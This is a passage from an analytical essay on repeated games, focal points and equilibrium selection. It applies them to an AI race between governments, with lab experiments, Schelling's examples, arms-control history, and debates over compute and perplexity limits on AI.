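The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting data. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race either. In the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

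The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that participants responded to their rival's moves. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. People who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later, though this link weakened once the regressions included the rival's moves.

The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, participants who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this association was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions, and only barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. These findings are all exploratory, and Fernández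 Domingos and Han caution that they show associations rather than causes.

The game also differs from a prisoner's dilemma. Leaving aside the prize and the risk, these are the payoffs in each round:

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, each player does better by choosing Unsafe, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But here both players also do better when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe, so they have no reason to want mutual restraint in a single round. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Only the possible setback at the end of the race can make restraint better for both. Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each over the whole race. Two who always choose Unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, which is less than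 59 once the maximum risk of a setback exceeds about 13 percent.

If players could only choose between always Safe and always Unsafe, both would be stable at maximum risks between about 52 and 92 percent. The 60 and 90 percent treatments fall inside this range, which might explain why behavior was the same in both. But the prediction changes if players can also copy their rival's last move, starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Among these four strategies, only those that lead to nearly constant Unsafe play are stable at 60 percent, and only the one that starts Safe and then copies is stable at 90 percent. Unsafe choices should therefore have nearly disappeared in the 90 percent treatment, but they did not. The researchers' evolutionary model comes close to the observed behavior only when it includes a lot of random choice.

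At 90 percent, a player can also score higher on average by losing on purpose, because only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind and expects 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival throughout. A real accident with advanced AI could harm the losing side as well, so the game is a poor guide to how much danger would make governments hold back. Its evidence that people respond to a rival's racing by racing themselves is probably more useful, because it agrees with the results from ordinary repeated games.

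### From students to governments

This work may not apply well to states, because students may restrain out of kindness, which governments can't be expected to share. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested whether kindness explains restraint with 278 people who played repeated games and then decided how much money to give to a stranger. Generous people restrained more when restraint was not an equilibrium, but generosity barely predicted restraint when it was. Most participants also rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason to cooperate than helping their partner or doing the right thing. These findings make the results somewhat more relevant to governments pursuing their own interests.

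Larger groups cooperated less in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021). In the first round, 47 percent of participants cooperated when two people played, but only 10 percent did when four played under the same payoff setting. Under a more favorable setting, 72 percent cooperated in groups of four and 46 percent in groups of ten. Results from two-player games could therefore overstate how likely three or four governments are to avoid a race.

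States also cannot practice the game beforehand, whereas nearly all the evidence that payoffs predict restraint comes from people who had already played the same game several times. With the running example's payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 increases opening restraint from 51 to 58 percent in people's first match, but from 43 to 75 percent in their fifteenth. Rival governments may have long experience of each other from arms control and trade, but they have never been in a race for advanced AI. Their opening moves could therefore depend much less on the payoffs than those of practiced students do, which is a serious problem for prediction if opening moves tend to last.

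The New York students also played for much smaller stakes than governments do, earning about $26 on average with little to lose. Larger stakes might make governments think harder. But if restraining alone could leave a state permanently weaker, it would stand to lose a lot from misplaced trust compared with what it would gain from mutual restraint. In the laboratory, restraint is rare under those conditions even when it is an equilibrium.

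In these experiments, a player is usually one person who can change course in seconds. A government has to reallocate budgets and persuade ministries, and it may find a racing program hard to stop once companies and agencies depend on it. Mutual racing might therefore last even longer between states than between students. Restraint could also last longer if it is written into law or if many officials have to agree before a government abandons it. The experiments offer little evidence on either possibility.

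Studies of serving officials playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas are very hard to find. The closest evidence comes from bargaining games, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. American policy and business leaders rejected low offers more often than ordinary participants did, even though refusing cost them money. They also made higher offers, apparently because they expected such refusals. This is a different kind of game, but it gives some reason to doubt that officials would follow their material payoffs more closely than students do.

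## How do players converge when payoffs do not tell them where?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who face several equilibria often settle on one by using details that the payoff table leaves out. In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York City, but they can't contact each other and nobody has told them where or when. Any place will do if both choose it, so the game has thousands of equilibria. According to the American Economic Association, many of Schelling's students chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an outcome players converge on because it stands out to all of them.

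Even if A likes Central Park best, A should go there only if B will be there, and B will go only if B expects A to be there. So A has to guess where B thinks A will look for B, and B has to make the same guess about A. Grand Central can work even if it is a poor place to meet, as long as each thinks the other will think of it. Many of the people Schelling asked lived in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

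Schelling thought the same process operates when people can talk. He said in an interview with the Richmond Fed that open negotiations also need something to bring the parties to a common expectation of the outcome. A negotiator who would accept anything between 40 and 60 percent has to guess where the other side will stop conceding, and an even split is an obvious place to stop.

### Changing the names

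In one of Schelling's simpler questions, two people each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match.

| | B says heads | B says tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A says heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A says tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Swapping "heads" and "tails" leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a theory that uses only the payoffs can't favor either word. Harsanyi and Selten required that renaming the options never change their selection theory's answer. In this game, such a theory has both players choose at random, and they match half the time. But 36 of the 42 people who answered Schelling's question said heads, so two of them drawn at random would match about three times in four.

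The name of a prisoner's dilemma can also change how people play it. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play the same game under two names. About two thirds cooperated in the first round when it was called the Community Game, and about one third when it was called the Wall Street Game. Tore Ellingsen and coauthors (2012) found that a similar effect disappeared when one player moved after seeing the other's choice. This suggests that the name mainly changed what players expected of each other rather than how much they cared about each other.

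In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) separated what people like from what they expect others to choose. They asked 88 people to answer a series of questions however they liked. Another 90 answered the same questions but earned money for matching an unknown partner's answers. The table gives the most common answer in each group.

| Question | Free to write anything | Paid to match a partner |
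|---|---|---|
| Any number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Any color | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Any boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| Any flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |

People who needed to match agreed far more often, and sometimes on a different answer. An analyst who knew only that blue was the favorite color would have predicted the wrong color. Later experiments have widely replicated the basic result, according to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*.

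### When several things stand out

An analyst can easily be wrong about whether people will use a feature that ought to stand out. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, gave business students in San Diego three cards, each with a name on it, and paid $5 to both members of a pair if they chose the same card. The students shuffled their cards first, so they couldn't coordinate by choosing the top card. Two cards always named American presidents and the third a Chinese city.

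| Cards | Chose the city when trying to match | Chose the city when looking for the odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% |

With two obscure presidents, most students used the rule "choose the one that is different". With two famous ones, they could easily see which card was different, but most didn't use the rule. In the second row, two students chosen at random would match only about a third of the time, no better than if everyone had picked blindly. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that famous names lead people to guess what others will find prominent, and that this fails when several names are equally prominent.

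Different groups may also use different rules. Gneezy and Rottenstreich discuss a 2010 study in which Nicholas Bardsley and coauthors gave Dutch participants a list of four European capitals and the German city of Mannheim. Only 17 percent guessed that a partner picking for no particular reason would choose Mannheim, but 44 percent chose it when they were trying to match. English participants saw Calais among four capitals, and 61 percent chose Paris. So the Dutch tended to look for the odd one out, while the English chose the most famous city. Either rule works if both players use it, but two governments with different histories and languages might find different limits obvious.

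### When one side gains more

The players in most of these experiments don't care which option they match on, which makes agreement easier than it is between states. Schelling also tried a version of heads or tails in which A got $3 and B got $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. In A's role, 16 of 22 people still chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in B's role. Schelling concluded that the need to agree can override the conflict over which agreement to choose.

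*The Power of Focal Points is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that a prominent option often fails to coordinate players when their payoffs differ even slightly. In one part of the study, people imagined trying to choose the same Chicago skyscraper as a student they couldn't contact. When both would earn the same amount at either building, about nine in ten chose the famous Sears Tower over a lesser-known building nearby. When their payoffs differed by one dollar in a hundred, agreement was much less common.

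In another part, pairs of players, A and B, played for real money, each choosing X or Y. B earned more if both chose X, and A earned more if both chose Y.

| Smaller and larger amount | A chose X | B chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

X was a useful focal point only when neither player had a reason to prefer one option. A payoff difference of ten cents pushed the chance of a match below the 50 percent that coin flips would give, because most players chose the option that paid their partner more. With larger differences, most players chose the option that paid them more. The behavior in the last row is close to the equilibrium in which players choose at random, where A chooses X a third of the time, B chooses it two thirds of the time, and they match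 44 percent of the time.

Focal points worked better in other experiments. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), players claimed valuable discs laid out on a table. Each disc was nearer to one player's side, but this did not affect its value. If both players claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Players tended to use the discs' positions to decide who should claim what, which made overlapping claims less common. In *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), players likewise used labels to coordinate even when payoffs were unequal.

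This may be partly because nearness links an object to a player, whereas the letter X doesn't suggest who should have the larger share. If so, focal points should work better for dividing territory, where rivers and old borders suggest who gets what, than for choosing between abstract rules. But in Isoni and Sugden's *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), players whom the layout favored sometimes declined the advantage.

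### Gas and nuclear weapons

Schelling's most famous examples from world politics are weapons that states had but did not use. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, yet none of them used it on the battlefields of Europe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* and later in *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that the two sides could have accepted many other limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defense, or only after a warning. Unlike "no gas", these limits would have required each side to guess which one the other had in mind, and then to argue in the middle of a war over whether a particular attack was within the rules.

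The main rival explanation is fear of retaliation. Each side could have gassed the other's cities, and German scientists wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against people who couldn't retaliate with gas. This fits deterrence better than a general convention. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) emphasized that armed forces organized around other ways of fighting didn't want gas, while Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traced a norm that set gas apart as illegitimate.

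Deterrence and focal points may explain different parts of the same outcome. Fear of a gas war explains why both sides wanted some limit, but it explains a limit of zero only if each side also believed that any use would lead to unrestricted use. That belief is an expectation about where the other side would stop, which is what Schelling was trying to explain.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons doesn't follow the amount of damage very closely. The smallest American warheads of the Cold War had a yield of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, about the same as the largest conventional bomb the United States has used since. American officials at first tried to erase the distinction, which John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called false in 1953. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling argued that nuclear weapons are different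 mainly because everyone has come to regard them as different, and that each year without use has strengthened the expectation that they won't be used.

Deterrence, again the obvious alternative explanation, easily accounts for restraint between Washington and Moscow. American restraint in Vietnam is harder to explain this way because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, although its allies did. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributed this restraint largely to moral revulsion, while T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use* (2009), gave more weight to the harm that use would do to a country's reputation. Experiments on public opinion give some reason to doubt that revulsion is strong enough to explain restraint. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike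 when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because they nearly always predict the same behavior, and there is only one history of non-use to test them against. Only Schelling's account predicts that using even a very small nuclear weapon would weaken restraint more than a conventional attack that caused the same damage, and this prediction is untested.

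### Courts and legal claims

A focal point can also come from an institution. Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast, in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993), applied this idea to the European Community's internal market. Its members all stood to gain from freer trade but could have organized it in many ways. They might have agreed on common standards for every product, or let each country apply its own rules to imports as long as it treated foreign and domestic goods alike. Garrett and Weingast argued that, under the folk theorem, many such arrangements were sustainable, so the shared gains couldn't explain which one the members chose.

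Garrett and Weingast's answer is a 1979 ruling by the European Court of Justice against Germany, which had blocked imports of French cassis because it contained less alcohol than German law required of fruit liqueurs. The ruling led to the principle of mutual recognition, under which a product that is legal in one member country can normally be sold in the others. The members then built much of the single market around this principle. States have to agree on what counts as cheating in order to punish it. In their account, the Court gave the members a shared idea of what cooperation required and what would count as cheating.

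The ruling may have mattered less than this account suggests. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier-Aitsahalia argued in 1994 that the European Commission turned a fairly narrow judgment into a general policy, and that the political fight over the Commission's interpretation did much to establish mutual recognition. Larger members may also have preferred mutual recognition for ordinary economic reasons. If so, payoffs influenced the outcome more than the label did.

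In *Bringing Law to the Table* (2013), Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel looked for the same effect across many territorial disputes since 1945, comparing the strength of each side's legal claim. They argued that law can act as a focal point when one side clearly has the better claim, because both governments can then see which settlement the law supports. If both claims are weak, or both are strong, the law doesn't single out a settlement. They found support for this argument in their evidence that a clear legal advantage for one side made a settlement reflecting that advantage more likely.

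The dispute between Libya and Chad over the Aouzou Strip illustrates this. A 1955 treaty between Libya and France, which then ruled Chad, had identified the border. In 1994 the International Court of Justice decided by 16 votes to 1 that the treaty settled the matter, and Libyan troops left within months. But Chad had also defeated Libya's army in 1987, so the law was not the only reason to expect withdrawal. It is also hard to isolate the law's effect on expectations in the statistical evidence, because a state that defies a clear legal ruling may lose support abroad, which would change its payoffs too.

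### Naming a focal point in advance

Almost any outcome stands out once it has happened. If Schelling's students had met at the Empire State Building, its height would have seemed to explain their choice. A focal point that an analyst identifies only afterwards does not help predict behavior, because the analyst could have found one for any equilibrium. Walt made a similar complaint about formal theorists who bring in outside variables to choose among equilibria.

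Following the laboratory work, an analyst could make a better prediction by listing the possible outcomes beforehand and asking people like the players which one they expect others to name. The analyst would predict that the players will converge on the leading answer, and any other result would count as a failure. This is a real risk. In the experiment with presidents and cities, a researcher who had predicted that everyone would choose Shanghai because it was the odd one out would have been wrong.

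The people surveyed also have to resemble the players. A survey of American researchers about AI limits is weak evidence of what Chinese officials consider obvious. Asking each group what it expects the other to say would be more useful. Finally, the prediction should differ from what the payoffs alone imply. If the predicted limit is also the best one for the stronger state, its success doesn't show that it was focal.

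By this standard, Schelling's interpretation of gas warfare is weak evidence because he made it after the war. Studies of territorial disputes provide stronger evidence because researchers can judge a legal claim from treaties that are older than the settlement, although they usually know how the dispute ended when they do so.

### A line for advanced AI

Restrain has been a single choice in the running example, but governments would have to decide what it means. Suppose two states would each accept any of ten limits on AI, all equally good for both, but restraint works only if both keep to the same one. A state whose rival keeps to a different limit gets the same payoffs as if the rival always raced. If nothing distinguishes the ten limits, each state has a 10 percent chance of choosing the same one as its rival. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger is then better than always racing only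 if the discount factor is at least 0.85. If one limit stands out enough that each state sees a 60 percent chance that the other will choose it, a discount factor of 0.57 is enough, so grim trigger can be the better choice even for much less patient states.

The most established measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. These rules impose duties above the threshold but don't forbid crossing it, though the thresholds could easily become candidates for a limit. Their roundness is no accident, since people trying to match each other's choices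 tend to pick round numbers. When Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money that others would also name, all but three chose a power of ten.

Compute is also fairly observable, since large data centers are hard to hide, but a fixed amount of it produces more capability every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, states could fully comply with a limit of 10²⁵ operations and still race to build more capable models, because after two years the limit would allow a model that had once needed eight times as much compute.

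In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits that use a different shared measure, perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model that always gives the actual next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, instead.

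A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

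Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger data centers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who for this reason considers perplexity a better basis for pacing, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for doing tasks well. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against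 a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to a larger gap between two OpenAI models with roughly equal losses: GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149.

A loss limit can rank models by capability in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, and a score of 149. A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked the less capable model and allowed the more capable one. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe.

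Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download and run, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

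Kaplan's other objection is that a company can easily game the number by changing how it trains or tests a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but would find it much harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into pieces, or trained its model to predict several pieces at once, because the company might have good technical reasons for doing so.

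Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger agreement. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test to replace the separate texts on which companies now measure loss. They also think auditors with access to training data and code would probably catch the worst abuses. American companies might admit such auditors, but the United States and China are much less likely to let each other's inspectors read the code of their best models. Without those inspectors, a state could go below the limit while reporting a perplexity above it.

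Perplexity also lacks an obvious place to set a limit. A loss of 0.9 is the same result as 1.30 in bits or a perplexity of 2.46, so whether a limit is a round number depends on the unit. All three figures also change with a different test. Negotiators would first have to agree on the text and the units, and each side could push for the version that suited its own models. The experiments with X and Y suggest that even a small difference in who gains could prevent them from settling on one.

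"No gas" avoided most of these problems. Zero is the same in every unit, even a single use is usually visible to the victim, and any use clearly breaks the rule. AI has few equivalent rules, because governments and companies want to keep using it. A rule that humans must stay in control, which American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed, is as simple as "no gas", but a rival can't easily see whether a government is following it. A ban on starting any training run above 10²⁶ operations would be easier to check from outside and uses a number officials already know. But the threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improved, and each revision would reopen the question of where to set it.

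## How have international relations scholars dealt with the problem?

Political scientists took up repeated games during a debate over whether states can cooperate. Realists, who see world politics as a contest for security and power, held that cooperation rarely lasts under anarchy, meaning the absence of any government above states. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and Kenneth Oye replied that states interact repeatedly, so fear of retaliation can partly substitute for courts and police.

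### From possible to likely

Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) reported two tournaments in which computer programs, most of them written by scholars, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod also described soldiers in the trenches of the First World War who faced the same enemy unit for weeks and often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Keohane's *After Hegemony*, published the same year, argued that international institutions can help states cooperate by making cheating easier to notice and by tying today's dealings to later ones. Oye's *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) collected case studies on security and economics.

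Scholars who argued that anarchy does not rule out cooperation were right, because a single cooperative equilibrium is enough to show it. But many people went further and reasoned, in Fearon's summary, that a longer "shadow of the future" (a higher discount factor) makes cooperation sustainable and therefore more likely. The folk theorem supports the claim that cooperation becomes sustainable, but not that it becomes more likely, because permanent arms racing is also an equilibrium at every discount factor.

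Scholars used simple models to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Since both states prefer mutual cooperation, it seemed natural to expect sensible governments to reach it. Tit-for-tat's tournament victories seemed to support this expectation, but they depended on which other programs had entered. In the running example, a lone tit-for-tat player among players who always race averages δ, less than the 1 that the racers get from each other. Axelrod recognized this problem and argued that cooperation could start in a small cluster of players who mostly meet one another, but two rival states have no other players to cluster with.

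The stronger reading, that repeated interaction should bring more cooperation, has lasted. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens wrote in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Not Seem to Work* (2023) that standard arguments suggest it. The theorem also allows arms races, however.

Laboratory evidence gives the claim some support. Experienced players show restraint more often as the discount factor rises, though they rarely do so where racing is the safer choice.

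### One game, two kinds of world politics

By the late 1980s the argument had turned to relative gains, which worried realists more than neoliberals, as Keohane and others became known.

Niou and Ordeshook (1991), in *Realism Versus Neoliberalism*, offered a way to reconcile the two theories. They built a game of states under anarchy and showed that it can have two quite different systems as equilibria. One is a balance of power, which does not guarantee every country's survival, so each has to watch its share of the world's resources. The other is collective security, which protects every country's sovereignty, so each can try to become richer even if others gain more.

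Multiple equilibria undermine the common practice of inferring what governments want from how they behave. A government that cares only about surviving and prospering would watch its rival's share closely under a balance of power but could ignore it under collective security. If the equilibrium changed from one to the other, an observer might wrongly conclude that the government's goals had changed.

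Collective security is a less robust equilibrium than a balance of power. Under collective security, a group of states might gain by changing their strategies together, and the threats that sustain the system may not be worth carrying out. Niou and Ordeshook therefore gave institutions a larger role in collective security. A balance of power depends less on institutions, which could be one reason realists find so many examples of it in history.

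*Less Filling, Tastes Great* (1994) argues that debating states' goals contributes little to a theory that explains and predicts conflict. It says scholars should instead study how countries coordinate on one equilibrium rather than another, how they can make an equilibrium more attractive, and how they can signal that they will keep to its strategies. These questions are much more useful to a forecaster than whether states have realist or neoliberal goals, but someone who accepts the paper's analysis still needs a way to tell beforehand which equilibrium a group of states will settle into.

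### Disagreement over the terms

Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states more often disagree about which of several good equilibria to choose than face a choice between a good one and a bad one. He studied international communications, including how countries divide up radio frequencies. All countries gain from a rule that prevents interference, but different rules favor different countries. Krasner concluded that power usually decides which rule they adopt.

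Fearon notes that the folk theorem implies a bargaining problem in practically every infinitely repeated game of mixed interests, because several agreements would hold and the parties rank them differently. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, A averages 4.05 if it races every other year while B always restrains, but 3 if both always restrain. A therefore has a reason to hold out for the lopsided deal.

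Krasner treated disputes over which agreement to adopt as an alternative to the prisoner's dilemma. In Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states face both problems in turn: they first bargain over the agreement and then have to enforce it.

In the bargaining phase, the states can choose between only two agreements, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out, although delay hurts both, until one gives in. They then move to the enforcement phase, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can detect cheating only after a delay. The states use grim trigger to sustain the agreement. If they expect that either agreement would collapse because of cheating, they have no reason to bargain seriously.

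Fearon's central result is that more patient states take longer to agree. Suppose the winner of the standoff gets 1 a year and the loser gets 0, while each state loses c a year until they agree. If both discount the future at a yearly rate r, where a lower r (equivalently, a higher discount factor) means more patience, winning is worth 1/r more than losing. A state is indifferent between giving in and waiting if its rival gives in at a yearly rate of rc, because the expected yearly gain from waiting, rc × 1/r, then equals the yearly loss, c. Either state may give in, so agreement comes at a yearly rate of 2rc, and the average wait is 1/(2rc) years.

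In Fearon's example, c is 5 and the discount rate r is 10 percent, so the average wait is one year and the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. If r falls to 2 percent, the average wait rises to five years and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to 18 percent. Patience still helps with enforcement, as cooperation theorists had said. Halving the discount rate doubles the detection delay at which an agreement can still be enforced, but it also doubles the time states can expect to spend arguing over the terms.

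Fearon also considers states that don't know how much the other loses from having no agreement. Suppose each state's loss is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about 4 years and one with a loss of 1.1 for about 17. At 5 percent, both periods double. The state with the smaller loss wins, which fits Krasner's emphasis on power.

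However, the delay result also has a multiplicity problem. The formula covers only equilibria with some chance of delay, but the model has others in which one state gives in at once, however patient both are. If the states can make compromise offers and know each other's costs, they agree immediately in standard bargaining models, whatever the discount rate. If the costs are private, there are usually many equilibria, and patience lengthens the standoff in only some of them. Fearon therefore predicts only that long standoffs will sometimes occur where earlier theory expected easy cooperation. Obvious focal points, such as those that Garrett and Weingast describe, might shorten them.

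### Evidence from trade and the Cold War

Trade talks fit Fearon's account fairly well. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of the 1960s, made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the next two rounds, too, the main obstacle was disagreement over who would concede, not fear of cheating. But Fearon points out that this evidence is biased. Governments negotiate seriously only when they expect an agreement to hold, so a study of negotiations will miss most cases in which fear of cheating kept them from negotiating.

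Fearon also compares disputes by how long an agreement is expected to last. Border settlements are supposed to be permanent, and Russia and Japan have argued over the Kuril Islands for decades. Central banks that want to prop up a currency for a few weeks tend to agree quickly. The model predicts this pattern, though most governments also care more about territory than about a few weeks of exchange rates.

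Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, yet they kept up an arms race that was expensive for both. They did so partly because neither could check what the other was doing. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it expected the inspectors to spy. The two sides first reached agreement where they didn't need inspectors. Each could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from a distance, which made the 1963 test ban easy to enforce, and in the later 1960s reconnaissance satellites made it possible to bargain over missiles.

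Fearon argues, though, that monitoring was not the main obstacle in the 1950s. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not indefinitely match American military output, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this provided for little in return. Dulles evidently thought the United States could hold out for better terms.

Matthew Evangelista, who studied the same negotiations, concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. A third possibility is that both sides would have preferred restraint but each expected the other to race. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both sides racing is one equilibrium even when both are patient, so the arms race that Fearon calls an anomaly for cooperation theory contradicts only the claim that patient states will cooperate.

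All three explanations predict the same missiles, so distinguishing them requires evidence about how officials reasoned. The Dulles memo favors Fearon's explanation, at least for one official on one side.

### Walt's objection

In a 1999 article, Walt complained that formal models in security studies produced few new ideas and that modelers seldom tested them carefully. Multiple equilibria take up little of its 44 pages, but they are probably its most serious challenge to prediction. Walt wrote that when a game has several equilibria, deduction alone cannot establish which outcome will occur.

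One of Walt's examples is a model of deterrence by Harrison Wagner, in which a challenger isn't sure whether a defender is strong or weak. In Wagner's equilibrium, a strong defender always retaliates against a first challenge, a weak one does so only occasionally, and retaliation makes a second challenge less likely. Barry O'Neill found another equilibrium of the model, in which neither kind of defender retaliates the first time and the challenger always challenges again. A government deciding whether to retaliate could therefore find support in the model for either policy.

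Walt also argued that when modelers use ideas, institutions or culture to explain why states chose one equilibrium, the explanation comes from those outside factors, and the modelers could have given it without the game.

This is only partly fair. When two people can win a prize by naming the same side of a coin and both say "heads", the word's prominence explains why they chose it, but the payoffs explain why they wanted to match and why neither would switch afterwards. Similarly, a game can explain why an arrangement lasts even if something else explains why states adopted it. But a forecaster needs to know which arrangement states will adopt, and the outside factor provides nearly all of that information.

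Walt misstated the folk theorem as a result about repeated games with incomplete information. The original versions assume that every player knows everyone's payoffs and sees every move, and Fudenberg and Maskin, whom Walt cites, treat incomplete information separately. The correct version strengthens Walt's case, because it means better intelligence about payoffs would not solve the problem.

### What the replies answered

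*International Security*, the journal that had published Walt's article, printed five replies later that year. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, argued that logical consistency comes before every other test of a theory. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a contradictory theory can fit whatever happens. Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, defended models because readers can see which assumptions produce a conclusion. He complained that existing theories could "explain" almost any outcome after the fact, and argued that nobody can test a theory without knowing what it predicts.

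Neither reply discusses multiple equilibria, and both set standards that repeated games have trouble meeting. A repeated game with patient players is logically consistent, but as Rasmusen showed, almost any finite record of behavior fits one of its equilibria. Evidence therefore can't count against it either, until someone specifies which equilibrium to expect.

The main arguments of the other three replies do not help solve the problem. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, faulted Walt for seeming to tolerate logical inconsistency. Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, praised formal work for producing specific and connected propositions. Martin also counted the methods used in six leading journals and found little sign that modelers were taking over the field. Niou and Ordeshook (1999), in *Return of the Luddites*, conceded that researchers rarely test competing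 models against each other and that much of what they call theory hardly counts as theory. Walt (1999), in *A Model Disagreement*, answered all five replies and held to his original position.

Powell's case for openness suggests a partial answer to Walt. O'Neill could find the second equilibrium in Wagner's model because Wagner had written the model down. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow say that they and a coauthor once published a surprising equilibrium that turned out to be a mathematical error, which was easy to find because their assumptions were explicit. A verbal theory of deterrence may allow just as many outcomes without anyone noticing. Formal models therefore make the uncertainty that Walt objected to harder to overlook, but they may not cause it.

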